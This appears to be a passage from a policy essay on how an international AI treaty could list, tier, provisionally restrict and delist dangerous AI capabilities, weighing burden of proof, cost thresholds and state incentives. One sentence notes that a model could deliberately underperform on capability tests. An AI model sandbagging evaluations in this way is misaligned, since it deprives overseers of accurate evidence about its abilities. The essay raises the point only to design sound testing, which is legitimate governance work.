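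Automated AI research kills nobody directly, so assessors could disagree about where to list it. A sceptic could leave it off the schedule on the grounds that no one has documented a pathway from it to any outcome in the table. A cautious assessor could put it at level 4 because it might produce every other dangerous capability, including one that ends human control. Raman and colleagues avoid this problem by making a substantial acceleration of AI research a threshold in itself. Drafters could add a similar rule that places a capability in the middle tier if it would probably bring a top-tier capability within reach. Developers would then have to accept outside tests and guard against theft, but they would not need a licence.

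Assessors would disagree most about mass persuasion. A sceptic would put it in the bottom tier, expecting $5 billion a year of fraud that banks and police can contain. A cautious assessor would put it in the top tier, expecting propaganda that ends free elections across a continent and leaves nobody able to organise against it. The most important step towards that second outcome, from persuasive skill to the fall of a democracy, still lacks evidence. One of the persuasion thresholds in Raman and colleagues requires misinformation that is already "causing immediate severe harms", so it would give no warning.

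| Capability | Sceptical assessor | Cautious assessor | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks on hardened systems | Middle | Top | How long the damage lasts |
| Help with novel pathogens | Middle | Top | How soon a vaccine arrives |
| Automated AI research | Not listed | Top | Whether a pathway can run through other capabilities |
| Mass persuasion | Bottom | Top | Whether persuasion can end democracy |

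The criterion turns each of these disagreements into a question that engineers, doctors or political scientists can study, though it does not settle them. It works best for hacking and pathogens, where even the sceptic would require testing. Putting persuasion on a research list, with a deadline for better evidence, is easier to defend than placing it in either tier.

### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions on the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms do in other high-risk industries. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the yearly chance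 of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000.

If states carry the whole burden of proof, they will wrongly omit some capabilities from the list, because developers hold most of the evidence and can withhold it. If developers have to prove safety instead, some capabilities will be wrongly listed. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, and Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions. A safety review that required such proof would therefore be a ban in effect.

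Splitting the burden of proof would reduce both errors. The state proposing a listing would document the pathway, and after the listing each developer would have to show that its own system falls below the capability threshold. Showing that a system lacks an ability is much easier than showing that it is safe, because failing a test for a precursor ability is usually enough. A model could deliberately underperform on such tests, so testers would need access to versions trained to show their full ability.

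Developers also need an incentive to test for dangerous capabilities. Raman and colleagues warn against setting thresholds so low that any detectable increase in ability counts as intolerable, because that would penalize companies for running sensitive tests in good faith.

### Whether worse harms need less proof

If a wrongful omission could kill millions of people and a wrongful listing only adds paperwork, it makes sense to list on weaker evidence. A simple model shows how much weaker. Let C be the yearly cost of the duties, H the harm if the worst case happens, and p its yearly chance without the listing. If the duties would prevent the harm completely, listing is worthwhile when

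p × H > C

The table gives the lowest chance that would justify each kind of duty, with invented costs.

| Duties | Worst case of $100 billion | Worst case of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and security, at $1 billion a year | 1% | 0.01% |
| A ban, at $50 billion a year | 50% | 0.5% |

The probability of harm needed to justify a duty falls with the severity of the harm and rises with the burden of the duty. For any given harm, a ban requires a probability 50 times as high as mandatory testing does. A "plausible pathway" standard might therefore be adequate for testing but too weak for a ban.

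Taken literally, though, the formula is another form of expected-harm ranking and has the same problem with unknown probabilities. If extinction is valued at the minimum estimate of $600 trillion, a 1 in 600,000 chance of it would justify testing, but no committee could distinguish that chance from 1 in 6 million. Two fixed standards would be easier to apply. A documented pathway above the minimum probability could be enough to require testing and security, while a ban would also require independent evidence, from an experiment or a past event, for every step.

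Drafters also have to decide how to treat inconclusive test results. Suppose a threshold is a 15-point rise in the share of novices who complete a laboratory task. A trial finds a rise of 8 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from −2 to 18, a range that includes the threshold. Raman and colleagues would treat this as a reason to run a larger trial. A treaty should also specify which duties apply until that trial's results arrive, because a developer could otherwise gain from running small, inconclusive trials.

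Acting in error can also cause extreme harm. MIRI's draft would let a state sabotage or bomb another state's AI hardware on "credible evidence" that the other state is trying to build superintelligence. The action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. A mistaken attack on a nuclear power's data centres could still start a war that kills millions, so severity is as much a reason to require stronger proof here as to accept weaker proof.

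### Provisional listing with an expiry date

When evidence is incomplete, states can list a capability for a limited time. In MIRI's draft, the agency's director can change computing limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so an annual conference would have been too slow.

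An expiry date also determines who gains from deadlock. Under MIRI's emergency rule, the restriction ends if the council cannot agree. Under the Stockholm Convention, inaction makes the restriction stricter, because listings have no end date but a state's exemption for a particular use normally expires after five years. The conference can extend the exemption by up to five more years, and the state has to justify its continuing need before any review.

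A provisional listing should probably expire automatically if people could contain the harm. If the capability were then wrongly left off the list, states would see the damage and could respond, and the expiry date would push those who want the listing to find better evidence. When nobody could contain the harm, the listing should stay until states vote to end it, because a catastrophe might be the first sign that the capability should have been listed.

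A provisional listing that never expires could keep a useful medical system from patients for years on evidence that no one has rechecked. Drafters could limit this harm by attaching only light duties to provisional listings. For example, they might forbid developers to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone, but allow supervised use through the developer's own servers.

### Evidence for taking a capability off the list

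The AI Act allows the Commission to remove a use from its list if the use "no longer poses any significant risks" and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. For AI capabilities, the best evidence for removal would be that a step in the documented pathway to harm had been blocked. For example, if every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders reliably, an attacker might be unable to build a virus even with a model's help. A better vaccine or a failed replication of an earlier trial could also justify a review.

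Years without harm are weaker evidence for delisting a capability, since the listing itself may have prevented the harm. It is also a poor reason to delist a capability that other models already have it. Raman and colleagues call this reasoning a slippery slope, because if developers compare each new model only with those already available, the accepted level of risk can keep growing. One exception is when anyone can download a model with the capability, because licensing other developers may then achieve little and states might do better to spend the money on defences.

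Keeping a harmless capability on the list denies people its benefits, including some that may save lives. Removing a dangerous one can be worse, because states can list it again but cannot recall weights that someone published in the meantime. If states moved a capability down one tier at a time and allowed developers to publish the weights only at the last step, people would have a chance to notice a mistake.

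### When states have an interest in the answer

Governments may not assess severity honestly. A country has a reason to call the harm from automated hacking tools minor if its companies lead in making them, and catastrophic if it has no such companies. The usual response is to have scientists make the technical judgement and to require everyone to argue in public.

The Rotterdam Convention, which lets countries refuse imports of hazardous chemicals, shows the limits of that reply. Its scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer. But listing requires consensus, and a handful of states, including the major producers Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked it at successive conferences since 2006, even though listing would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent and would not ban the trade.

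The committee evidently did its job, but the voting rule let producers ignore it. Under the Stockholm Convention, if the parties cannot reach consensus, three quarters of those voting can list a chemical, though a party may opt out. MIRI's draft goes further, with a 15-member council that would decide most matters by majority, without a veto, and would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Such a rule stops one producer from blocking a listing, but it gives the United States and China a reason not to join.

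A committee is better at stopping exaggeration. Under the Stockholm Convention, it can set aside a proposal that fails the screening criteria, and it must make its evaluation available to all parties. A state can resubmit the proposal and, after a second rejection, appeal to the conference, which must base its decision on the same criteria. In an AI treaty, such a committee could reject a proposal to list a rival's product that documents no pathway to harm.

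Publishing the reasons for a listing is harder for AI than for chemicals. The Stockholm Convention does not let states treat information on human health and safety as confidential. But a full description of the pathway from an AI model to a pandemic could serve as instructions for an attacker, and companies may withhold evidence that would help their competitors. A workable rule would be to publish the severity level, the evidence behind it and any dissenting opinions, and to show the dangerous details only to cleared experts from several countries. Outsiders would still be unable to check the most important steps in the pathway.

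Some disagreements are honest, because the same damage can be far more serious for a poor country than for a rich one. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A committee drawn only from the states that build advanced AI would know the most about the systems, but it could easily underrate harms that fall mainly on other countries.
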